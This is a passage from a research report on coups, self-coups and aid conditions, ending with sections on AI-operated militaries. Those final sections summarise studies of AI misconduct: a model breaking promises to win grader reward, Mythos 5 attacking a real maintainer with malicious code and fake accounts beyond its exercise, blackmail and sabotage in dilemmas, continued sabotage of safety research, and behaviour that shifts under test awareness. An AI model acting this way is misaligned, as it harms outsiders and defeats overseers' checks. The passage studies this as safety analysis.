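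Savage and Caverley doubt that lessons about civilian control have much effect. They cite a small survey of former trainees that found little sign of changed values. In their own data, training was associated with more coups even in democracies, where the lessons should be easiest to apply. The lessons could also backfire. A former professor at the US National Defense University, one of whose students had attempted a coup, worried about "profound contradictions between the ideal they are taught" and what officers find at home.

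Course content may also matter. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, analyzed 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the United States trained Latin American soldiers. Counterinsurgency courses, which prepare soldiers to fight enemies inside their own country, increased the army's political influence, while courses in conventional warfare strengthened civilian control. The study measures political influence rather than coups, but it suggests that counting all trainees together mixes the effects of courses that work in opposite directions.

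### Who gets trained

Lists of US-trained coup leaders are weak evidence that training causes coups. Governments tend to send promising officers abroad, and those officers are also the most likely to reach a position from which they could lead a coup. Comparing countries avoids this problem, because IMET takes some of the best officers from each country instead of the best in the world.

Savage and Caverley's finding that training is associated with higher coup risk could still depend on which countries receive training. The United States usually cuts training after a coup, and countries with a recent coup are the most likely to have another. This should make training look safer than it is, so it can't explain their finding. But an unmeasured danger, such as a worsening border conflict, could lead a government to seek training and also provoke its officers to attempt a coup. Savage and Caverley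 matched similar cases with and without training, but they acknowledge that matching doesn't remove this kind of bias.

Savage and Caverley's data also cover only part of US training for foreign militaries. In fiscal year 2015, the United States spent $876.5 million training about 76,400 foreign students, and about $300 million of that was aid. IMET is an aid program, so it can account for at most about a third of the spending. Savage and Caverley expect other programs, which put less emphasis on civilian control, to carry a greater risk of coups. They found similar results when they added a counterterrorism program, but the effect of most US training on coup risk remains untested.

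### Classmates as conspirators

Officers can form the same kinds of ties at home. In *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster studied national military academies, which train cadets to become officers, from 1950 to 2004. Having at least one academy was associated with an annual coup risk about 1.8 percentage points higher. Coup attempts occurred in 4.8 percent of the country-years in their data.

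Military academies may raise coup risk for two reasons. They teach officers a shared idea of what the army is for, which may conflict with what the government wants. They also create friendships that last for decades, so plotters know whom they can approach safely. The core of Egypt's Free Officers came from a single academy class, and so did the leaders of each of Thailand's coups in 1981 and 1991. About two weeks after the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey announced that it would close its military academies.

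The timing fits the friendship explanation. An officer needs at least 15 years after graduation to command a battalion, so an academy should matter most long after it opens. Böhmelt and colleagues found an odds ratio for coups of about 2 when they looked at whether a country had an academy one year earlier, and more than 3 when they looked 16 to 19 years earlier.

Böhmelt and colleagues conclude that academies raise the risk mainly outside democracies, though their evidence for that difference is thin. Their coefficient for democracies (0.86) is larger than those for autocracies (0.78) and mixed regimes (0.50), but the democracies had only 32 coup attempts, so the estimate is too imprecise to be significant. Academies may be just as risky in the democracies studied.

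Quinlivan argued that better education could protect a government, because skilled officers understand how risky a coup is and rely on detailed plans that the security services can discover. The results on academies and foreign training suggest that, on average, education helps plotters more than it protects governments.

### The US ban on aid after a coup

Since the 1980s, US law has restricted aid to governments that take power in a coup. The current rule, Section 7008 of the annual foreign aid law, bars direct aid to any government "whose duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup" or by a coup in which the military plays a decisive role. It exempts support for elections, and Congress has made separate exceptions for purposes such as humanitarian relief and counterterrorism. In practice, the ban mostly stops military aid. It ends when the secretary of state certifies that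 a democratically elected government has taken office.

Officials have a good deal of freedom in deciding when the ban applies, because the law sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't define "duly elected". The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) describes how they have used it:

| Case | US response | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
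| Honduras, 2009 | Suspended aid without invoking the ban | Called it a coup but not a "military coup" |
| Niger, 2010 | Suspended aid without invoking the ban | The president had already extended his rule unlawfully |
| Egypt, 2013 | Never decided whether it was a coup | Congress later allowed aid despite the ban |
| Thailand, 2014 | Applied the ban | Lifted it after elections in 2019 |
| Chad, 2021 | Didn't call it a coup | The ban never applied |
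| Gabon, 2023 | Applied the ban | Lifted it after elections in 2025 |

In September 2025 the ban was in force for Niger, Burkina Faso, Guinea, Myanmar, Mali and Sudan. Since 2023, the secretary of state has also been able to waive it for particular programs on national security grounds. The secretary first did so in 2024, to fund maritime security in Gabon.

The Section 7008 ban on aid after coups remained part of US policy in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for policymakers published in July, treats a decision about Section 7008 as a necessary part of any response to a coup, and a House appropriations bill, *H.R. 8595*, repeats the section's wording. But the threat of losing aid matters less when countries receive less of it. The Trump administration had already made broad cuts to foreign aid by the time soldiers took power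 in Madagascar in October 2025, according to News Central's *US Urges Madagascar to Uphold Constitutional Order*.

Given this record, plotters could reasonably expect a strategically important country to escape the ban. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States has also lost influence over coup leaders because they can turn to Russia or China instead.

### Deterring a coup or shaping what follows

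Outside pressure can discourage people from attempting a coup, or it can change what they do once they have power. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, show how the two are connected. In their model, plotters seize power with probability α. They can then hold an election, which is worth m to them, or try to rule without one, which works with probability β. Ruling without an election is worth 1 if it works, failure at either stage is worth 0, and the status quo is worth s. A coup is worthwhile if

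α × (the larger of β and m) > s

Suppose α is 0.6, β is 0.9, m is 0.5 and s is 0.4. The plotters stage a coup, which is worth 0.54 to them, and intend to stay in power. If the threat of losing aid lowers β to 0.4, their best plan after a coup is to hold an election. The coup is then worth only 0.3, so they are better off doing nothing. But if they dislike the government more, so that s is 0.2, they will still overthrow it and then hold an election.

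There is good evidence that elections became more common after coups once the Cold War ended. Goemans and Marinov found that 25 percent of successful coups from 1960 to 1990 were followed by competitive elections within five years, compared with 74 percent of those from 1991 to 2004. Western governments began to insist on elections once they no longer needed allies against the Soviet Union. This pressure could be strong. In Niger, where aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget, the leader of the 1999 coup promised the European Union early elections and asked for aid.

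If aid was the reason, countries that depended on it more should have held elections sooner, but only after the Cold War. Goemans and Marinov found this pattern, reporting that high dependence raised the yearly chance of an election from 12 to 30 percent. However, this compares countries two standard deviations below and above the average level of aid. Aid averaged 9.3 percent of GDP across their whole sample, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so the lower level would be negative, which is impossible. A more realistic comparison is between no aid and aid worth 20 percent of GDP. Their coefficient of 2.711 implies that this difference would multiply the odds of an election by about 1.7, raising a 15 percent yearly chance to about 23 percent.

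Evidence for deterrence is weaker. Coups became less common after 1991, as the model predicts, but the end of the Cold War changed many other things too. In the same draft, countries that depended more on Western aid were no less likely to have a coup, before or after 1991. Savage and Caverley cite later work by Goemans and Marinov as showing that conditions on aid did reduce the number of coups. But aid also makes power more lucrative, which may be why Collier and Hoeffler found more coups where there was more aid.

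Elections don't always remove the people who staged the coup. In about three-quarters of the cases that Goemans and Marinov could check, the coup leader was out of power after the vote. But Gabon's coup leader kept power through an election, and the United States then lifted its ban. Rewarding elections regardless of who wins gives coup leaders a reason to hold elections they expect to win.

### Neighbors and lenders

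Some regional organizations have democracy clauses, which commit their members to act against a government that takes power in a coup. These clauses could deter plotters better than American law does, because a landlocked country depends on its neighbors' ports and roads. Gassebner and colleagues note that some democracies are legally bound not to support governments installed by coups, and they found that having democratic neighbors was one of the more robust predictors of fewer coups. The clauses may not be the reason, since democratic neighbors may also bring trade or a more peaceful region. The African Union has failed to enforce its rule against coup leaders standing for election, which suggests that a clause alone isn't enough to deter plotters.

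Conditions on foreign money can also make a coup more likely. Casper argued in 2015 that countries face a higher risk under International Monetary Fund programs, which lend to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. The conditions limit what a government can hand out to powerful supporters, who may then turn against it. Countries go to the Fund when their economies are already failing, and slumps also raise the risk of a coup, but Casper attributes the higher risk to the loss of favors rather than the crisis itself. Gassebner and colleagues also describe an opposite effect, in which plotters gain less by capturing a state that depends on foreign lenders.

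### What would still matter with AI-operated forces

Foreign training mostly helps plotters lead and recruit other soldiers, so it would matter much less if machines replaced those soldiers. Prestige and old friendships could still help a general win over the few remaining commanders. The riskiest training might be technical. An engineer who learned from a foreign supplier how to override a robot force would keep that knowledge after being dismissed, just as Sanogo kept his infantry training. The government could change the passwords but might not be able to fix every weakness the engineer knew about.

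Cuts in aid would still put pressure on any controller who needed foreign money or recognition. They would put pressure on an AI system acting for itself only if it needed foreign supplies. But the legal conditions for cutting aid might not be met. Section 7008 doesn't cover a president who seizes extra power, since nobody has deposed the head of government. If a contractor used the army's robots to remove an elected president, lawyers could dispute whether the military had played a decisive role.

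A foreign supplier that could shut down the machines or withhold their software would have a new kind of leverage. The closest existing practice is for the US to suspend programs that train and equip foreign forces, as it usually does when Section 7008 applies. A suspension takes effect slowly, and the soldiers can keep fighting with what they have. Goemans and Marinov argue that outsiders can rarely act fast enough to stop a coup, so their pressure mainly affects β, the chance of holding on to power. A remote shutdown could take effect within hours and reduce α, the chance of seizing power at all. In the example above, lowering α from 0.6 to 0.3 would make the coup worth only 0.27 even to plotters who were sure to face no later penalties, so they would not attempt it.

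Withholding updates would be much weaker than a shutdown, because the machines could keep working for months. But a shutdown would require the supplier, or its government, to decide within hours who the lawful ruler was. US officials have sometimes avoided that decision for years, as they did with Egypt. Western governments supported some coups during the Cold War, and a supplier's government that wanted a coup to succeed could shut down the machines defending the president instead.

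Governments would have good reason to refuse machines that a foreign power could switch off, especially in wartime. They might buy from a country that made no demands about democracy, as juntas now turn to Russia, or pay more to build their own. Governments would be most likely to accept a foreign off switch if they feared their own generals more than they feared the supplier.

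## When do soldiers go along with a self-coup?

Obedient soldiers protect a president against a coup, but their obedience is the danger in a self-coup, where the president is the one breaking the law. The president already commands the army and doesn't have to recruit battalions in secret. But as Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze point out in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (2022), lawmakers and judges won't go home just because a president illegally tells them to, so somebody has to force them to leave.

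Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their coup data. By their rules, South Korea had no coup attempt in 2024, although its president sent troops to parliament that December. A model fitted to their data therefore can't show what makes a self-coup likely.

### How common self-coups are

Researchers who count self-coups disagree about what qualifies. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, include both sudden and slow expansions of power, such as evading term limits, and cover 279 leaders in 132 countries. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts only rapid moves and rejected 90 candidate events that didn't fully meet the criteria. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* looks only at leaders who refuse to leave office when they are due to. In Asia Times in December 2024, Chin and Wright, two of the researchers behind the Colpus dataset, described their list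 of self-coups by elected leaders.

| List | Period | Events | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | 495 | – |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | 147 | – |
| *Leadership Transitions and Survival* | 1945–2024 | 110 | 79% |
| Chin and Wright, elected leaders only | 1945–2024 | 46 | Over 80% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, dictatorships | 1951–2021 | 21 | 86% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, presidential democracies | 1951–2021 | 7 | 29% |

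Goldsmith counted about two self-coups a year, or roughly three for every ten coup attempts. Self-coups seem to be getting more common. Chin and Wright date a third of the cases on their list to the most recent decade, and report that self-coups have overtaken coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s.

Chin and Wright find that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, while Pion-Berlin and colleagues find that only two of seven did in presidential democracies. One more success would have raised the second rate from 29 to 43 percent, so chance may explain some of the gap. Different definitions probably explain more of it, because Chin and Wright include interference in elections and attacks on opposition parties, which a president can often carry out without troops. Only a quarter of their cases involved an emergency declaration. A president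 who openly confronts a congress or a court seems to run a much greater risk of failure.

Presidents may accept that risk because they have little to lose. In the formula from Gassebner and colleagues, with B at 10 and C at −10, a president who values the status quo, S, at 4 needs a 70 percent chance of success. A president who expects impeachment and prison might value it at −6, and would then need only a chance above 20 percent. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite research by Gretchen Helmke, who finds that self-coups are more likely when the stakes are high and the president's party is in a minority and can't make deals with other parties.

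### Old democracies are safer from coups than from presidents

*The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014) counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 of them and executive takeovers caused 27. Executive takeovers are a broader category than self-coups because they include gradual ones, such as Hugo Chávez's in Venezuela.

Poverty and a stagnant economy are associated with a higher risk of both coups and executive takeovers, but the other predictors differ. Coups were most likely in countries that had been military dictatorships, and were the main way democracies ended during the Cold War. Executive takeovers tend to happen in new democracies with a lot of natural resources or a presidential constitution.

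A democracy's age also matters differently for coups and for takeovers by its own leaders. The full study, Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), uses a change-point model to test for an age at which the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. For coups, that happens after about two decades of democracy, when the yearly risk falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. This lowers the chance of a coup over ten years from 26 percent to 5 percent. The model shows no such drop for takeovers. With only 27 takeovers in two centuries, it could have missed a modest one, but a long record without coups is still poor evidence that a democracy is safe from its own leaders.

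### Peru, 1992

President Alberto Fujimori's party had only a handful of seats in Peru's congress. In April 1992, he shut congress down after it resisted his demand to approve decrees giving him extraordinary powers to fight terrorism. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, the army surrounded the building with tanks and kept the lawmakers out, so they couldn't meet there to vote against him. Fujimori ended up with a legislature that did what he wanted.

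Peru's army obeyed Fujimori from the start and had little reason to reconsider. TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed* reports that most Peruvians supported him, partly because earlier efforts to defeat the Shining Path guerrillas had failed. Voters re-elected him in 1995.

### Guatemala, 1993

President Jorge Serrano tried to copy Fujimori a year later. He was under investigation for corruption and feared impeachment. In May 1993 he announced that he was dissolving congress and the highest courts. The army didn't stop him at first, but the Constitutional Court declared his action void, and protests grew. Within about a week the generals had withdrawn their support, and Serrano left office.

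The delay gave Serrano's opponents time to organize and gave the generals a ruling they could cite. The ruling's own effect is hard to judge, because by then the generals could also see that he was losing.

### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. His party held only 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. The decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to the text quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Yoon sent elite units to occupy key institutions, and soldiers and police went to the Assembly.

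South Korea's parliament can't veto martial law in advance, but it can demand that the president lift it. Enough lawmakers got into the building to hold a vote, and shortly after 1 a.m., all 190 present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m., according to the timeline in *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*.

The soldiers obeyed the order to go to parliament but balked at using force there. In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Kang Won-taek traces their reluctance partly to the memory of May 1980, when troops of the military government killed pro-democracy protesters in the city of Gwangju. Parliament acted in about two and a half hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said parliament could act that quickly because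 citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

The attempt was also badly prepared. Chin and Wright find it very unusual that Yoon apparently acted without the support of his own party's leaders. According to GIGA, a German research institute, a less amateurish attempt might have worked, since Yoon had placed loyalists in important commands (GIGA 2025).

The trials that followed have gone on for two years. In February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On December 4, an appeals court reduced another sentence from 30 years to 23, in a case over drones Yoon had ordered into North Korea about two months before he declared martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced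 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the flights were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) adds that the former defense minister also received 23 years and the former head of military counterintelligence received 10.

Other rulings have favored the defendants. On November 19, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Han Duck-soo, who was prime minister at the time. EconoTimes' *South Korea's Supreme Court Sends Han's Martial Law Case Back* (2026) reports that Han had proposed holding a Cabinet meeting that night, but the court found too little proof of what he intended by it. A week later, the court upheld Yoon's acquittal on a charge of lying about the same meeting. Prosecutors had argued that he first called only six Cabinet members,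 then summoned more to reach a quorum and make martial law look legitimate, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

### Why armies acquiesce

Pion-Berlin and colleagues compare nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic, including the United States in 2021. The presidents who succeeded in closing another branch of government, in Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay, all had the army's support. Of those who failed, only Nayib Bukele of El Salvador had it. In 2020 he entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. He withdrew his threats after the Supreme Court ruled against him.

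Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing decides the outcome of a self-coup. But the evidence is also consistent with armies abandoning presidents who are already failing. In Ecuador in 2005, congress voted to depose President Lucio Gutiérrez before the army withdrew its support. Chin and Wright give party leaders a larger role and say that open military support isn't always decisive.

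Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, asks which armies are likely to go along with a self-coup. One motive is self-interest, and an army that previous governments have neglected is easier to win over. Before Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, froze parliament in July 2021, he made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of the Covid response, and promoted senior officers to ranks they had rarely held.

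The other reason is professionalism. Officers who have learned to stay out of politics may think that refusing the president's order would itself be political. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". Armies with a history of political involvement, such as Guatemala's, have been more willing to refuse. *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups* describes such an army as one more veto player for a president to deal with.

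If this is right, the armies least likely to overthrow a president are the most likely to help one break the law. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?*, also by Grewal, tests this on 80 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010, using the share of the budget that the previous dictator spent on the military:

| The army the new democracy inherited | Fell to a coup within ten years | Risk of a takeover by the elected leader |
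|---|---|---|
| Most powerful (over 30% of the budget) | 40% | Lower |
| Most neglected | Under 10% | About three times as high |

Part of the difference in takeovers would arise anyway, because a democracy that has already fallen to a coup can't then fall to its president. But losing 40 percent of the democracies with powerful armies would not produce a threefold gap. A bigger weakness is that the budget share doesn't show whether the army helped in any particular takeover. Some important cases also don't fit, such as Peru, where the army had governed until 1980 and still backed Fujimori.

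Chin and Wright note that soldiers can also get nervous and defect when crowds oppose a self-coup. Fujimori faced little public opposition. Presidents can try to prevent defections by promoting loyal officers, as Yoon did. But *Supporters or Bystanders?*, a Kellogg Institute research project on Latin America, argues that armies may resist if they see a president's attempts to control them as a threat to their autonomy.

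Officers can also refuse before anyone gives the order. In June 2020, the authorities forcibly cleared peaceful protesters from a square, and General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, then walked through it with Donald Trump. Milley later apologized publicly, and in a speech that November he said that American soldiers take no oath to "a tyrant or a dictator". Pion-Berlin and colleagues read this as a signal to the White House to leave the army out of its plans.

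Foreign pressure can help officers refuse to support a self-coup, and Grewal cites reports that it was decisive in Brazil in 2022, when the generals declined to keep Jair Bolsonaro in power. But most donors' rules on suspending aid cover only military coups. After Saied's self-coup, the United States cut military aid to Tunisia slowly and only by half. This may help explain why Goldsmith finds that countries receiving more aid after a self-coup tend to be less likely to hold competitive elections. Goemans and Marinov found that after ordinary coups since the end of the Cold War, countries receiving more aid were more likely to hold such elections.

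### Machines that always obey

A president whose military was operated by AI would still have most of the same reasons to attempt a self-coup, such as frustration with an opposition majority in the legislature or fear of prison. But AI-operated forces would change how easily the president could get an illegal order carried out.

If Yoon had sent machines that obeyed the commander-in-chief's orders above everything else, neither memories of 1980 nor fear of a trial would have restrained them, and they could have sealed the Assembly before the lawmakers got in. With such machines, Saied would not have needed to do favors for the Tunisian army either. Roff argued on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2016 that autonomous weapons could free an authoritarian leader from having to keep armed supporters content.

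In Grewal's terms, such a force would have no self-interested reason to go along with a self-coup, but it would obey completely. It would resemble a perfectly apolitical army, one that would never plot against the president but would help the president break the law without hesitation.

The danger could appear well before full automation. A commenter on Roff's post pointed out that riot-control robots with remote human operators would need fewer people than a police force does. The operators could sit together in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them, and digital records would show who was stalling. Operators would find it much harder to get away with the passive obedience that helped to save South Korea's parliament.

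Even if every soldier obeyed, a self-coup could fail. Bukele had his soldiers' support and still backed down. A president whose party, courts and civil servants all refused to cooperate would control the buildings but might struggle to govern, at least while the government depended on people to run it.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

The alternative is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that require AI systems to follow the law. But in one of their scenarios, a government rushing to deploy robot soldiers trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without clear guidance on which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders.

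A refusal rule that worked could deter a self-coup as well as stop one under way. A president who knew in advance that the machines would not close a parliament would have little reason to order them to, so the rule would have the same effect as Milley's warnings. It might also avoid the trade-off that Grewal finds in human armies. Generals who are willing to defy a president often have political ambitions, but a machine could refuse an order without having such ambitions. Both benefits depend on whether designers can make the refusal reliable.

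It is harder to decide what counts as unlawful. Martial law is a legal power in South Korea, so the declaration alone would not have given a machine grounds to refuse. A rule that allowed martial law only in response to a real threat could have failed if the drone flights had provoked North Korea into attacking. A rule that required a Cabinet quorum would have given Yoon a reason to summon a few more ministers. The soldiers had to choose within hours, and after two years the courts are still arguing about parts of that night.

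Here is how four possible rules might have worked in the three cases, if machines had followed them exactly:

| Rule | Peru 1992 | Guatemala 1993 | South Korea 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the president | Congress stays shut | Congress stays shut | Machines can seal the Assembly |
| Refuse once a court rules against the order | Obey until a court rules | Refuse after the Constitutional Court's ruling | Obey all night, since no court ruled in time |
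| Stand down if parliament votes against the order | Obey, if lawmakers can't meet | Obey, if lawmakers can't meet | Depends on who reaches the chamber first |
| Never keep lawmakers out of parliament | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The last rule works best because it forbids a specific act and doesn't require the machines to judge whether an emergency is real. But it would need exceptions. If there were a bomb in the legislature, the machines should keep everyone out, but a president could falsely claim there was one. On January 6, 2021, the National Guard had to go to the US Capitol to protect Congress, so a simple ban on sending forces to a legislature would have helped the attackers. The speaker of parliament could decide when an exception applies, but then the machines would need to know who the lawful speaker was.

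Grewal recommends letting human officers refer doubtful orders to judges, since officers can't be expected to settle constitutional questions themselves. Machines could do the same and take no action until the judges ruled. In South Korea, that pause would have favored parliament. In Guatemala, Serrano had tried to dissolve the courts that would have ruled on his orders, so the machines would also have needed an instruction to keep recognizing those judges.

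A president who can appoint the head of the office that writes and updates these rules might be able to change the definition of an unlawful order months before giving one. This would serve the same purpose as putting loyalists in key commands, but it would provoke less resistance because machines would not resent the interference as officers sometimes do.

Letting a court, rather than the president, order the machines to stand down creates the opposite risk, because plotters who control or impersonate the court can disarm a lawful president and then stage an ordinary coup. Madagascar's new leader claimed to have a court order in 2025, which machines might have had to verify. Requiring a court and the speaker of parliament to agree before the machines refuse an order would make such a plot harder, but it would also take longer, and South Korea's lawmakers had about two and a half hours.

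## What do AI systems have in place of officers' motives?

An officer weighing a coup may think about pay, promotion, comrades, the good of the nation and the risk of execution. AI systems have no salaries or pensions, but they could help or hinder a coup because of what their training rewarded, what their operators tell them, a loyalty that somebody has secretly built in, or a mistake.

| What moves officers | Nearest counterpart in an AI system | Main difference |
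|---|---|---|
| Pay and promotion | Reward during training | Usually stops once the system is in use |
| Comrades | Other copies of the same system | Copies may act alike without any friendship |
| Ideology | Values and habits learned in training | Whoever controls the training can change them |
| Fear of punishment | Possibly, avoiding shutdown | Prison and disgrace have no obvious equivalent |

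The evidence so far comes from general-purpose language models, which write text and code and can operate other software, not from machines that guard buildings or carry weapons.

### Reward instead of pay

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The model's behavior looks the same in both cases until the grader rewards something the developers didn't want.

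In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was seeking reward by changing what it believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the task and keeping an explicit promise. They repeated this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training.

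| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it believed honesty would earn a reward. Such machines could therefore do very well on an army's loyalty tests even if they would break their promises as soon as they expected a reward for doing so.

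The effect was stronger in some tests than in others, and safety training might have reduced it. Reward also differs from pay in that a government can keep paying an officer for decades, while a model in the field may have no grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that without a grader, a reward-seeking model's behavior would no longer be tied to what its developers intended.

### Finishing the task at any cost

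In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and some safeguards were switched off. It went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

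*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. It added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every observed run. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. A direct order might have been more effective than an instruction in the notes.

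Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked after saying that attacking would cause harm. Asking a model whether it would obey an illegal order is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its clearly invalid arguments all supported that conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in separate incidents. An AI system ordered to clear a parliament might similarly decide that the lawmakers were actors in a drill.

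Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, though Astra usually said the results it saw were fabricated. The other six models tried in 8 percent of runs or fewer, and two never tried.

One of those two, GPT-5.5, mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. In Finer's terms, it may have had the disposition but lacked the opportunity. The newer Claude models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside their task, which is more reassuring. But they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that they were in a test, so they might act differently in a real operation.

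### Teaching values

Developers try to teach models to behave well, much as armies try to teach officers to respect civilian rule. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this. They placed an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
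|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Examples of giving users good advice about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the larger set with about 1/28 as much text. They also improved the model's behavior in a broader assessment, whereas training on dilemmas that resembled the test mainly improved the test score. A military that trained robots on many examples of refusing to close a parliament might therefore get robots that refused that order but obeyed an order to cut off the building's electricity.

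Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct arose because the model had little safety training in acting on its own, as opposed to chatting, and so fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AI. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If a contractor gave a model a new name and a military role, the model might behave less well, though the study didn't test this.

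These results are more encouraging than the evidence on training foreign officers, partly because researchers can train copies of one model in different ways and compare them. The results also show how easily someone with access to the training could teach a model other values.

### Copies instead of comrades

Soldiers may join a coup because they think their comrades already have. The closest evidence about AI comes from tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 started sabotage on its own, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. If military machines behaved this way, plotters might need to corrupt only the few that acted first. AISI cautions that it tested a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have known they were being tested.

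Copies of one model could also act together without influencing each other. Suppose a coup needs ten robot units, and each has a 90 percent chance of carrying out an illegal order. If the units respond independently, the chance that all ten comply is about 35 percent. If they run the same software and always respond alike, that chance is 90 percent, but the chance that all ten refuse also rises, from almost zero to 10 percent.

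### Rules against helping to seize power

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave and which the company uses in training. The constitution says that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help such people, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also lists a few things Claude must never do, and one of them is helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control.

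The constitution tells Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold whoever gains power to account, and whether the action is open or secret. These tests would count against most coups, but they would be harder to apply to a disputed term of office like the one in Guinea-Bissau.

The constitution has two gaps that matter for armed forces. It covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialized military model could follow other rules. It also asks Claude to become passive if someone takes control of it without authority, and not to resist being shut down or retrained. This is a sensible precaution in case a model wrongly believes it is resisting a coup, but in Davidson's scenario the coup succeeds because 90 percent of the machines do nothing.

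The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was less specific. It said that OpenAI would not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.

There is only indirect evidence about whether models would follow these rules in a coup. Järviniemi and colleagues tested cyberattacks, and the main tests by Kutasov and colleagues covered personal and workplace misconduct. Even a direct test would be hard to interpret. The constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's own figures suggest it doesn't always. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness inside the model were linked to a specific choice it made. Anthropic gave little indication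 of whether test awareness made the model look better or worse.

### When the army rejects the supplier's rules

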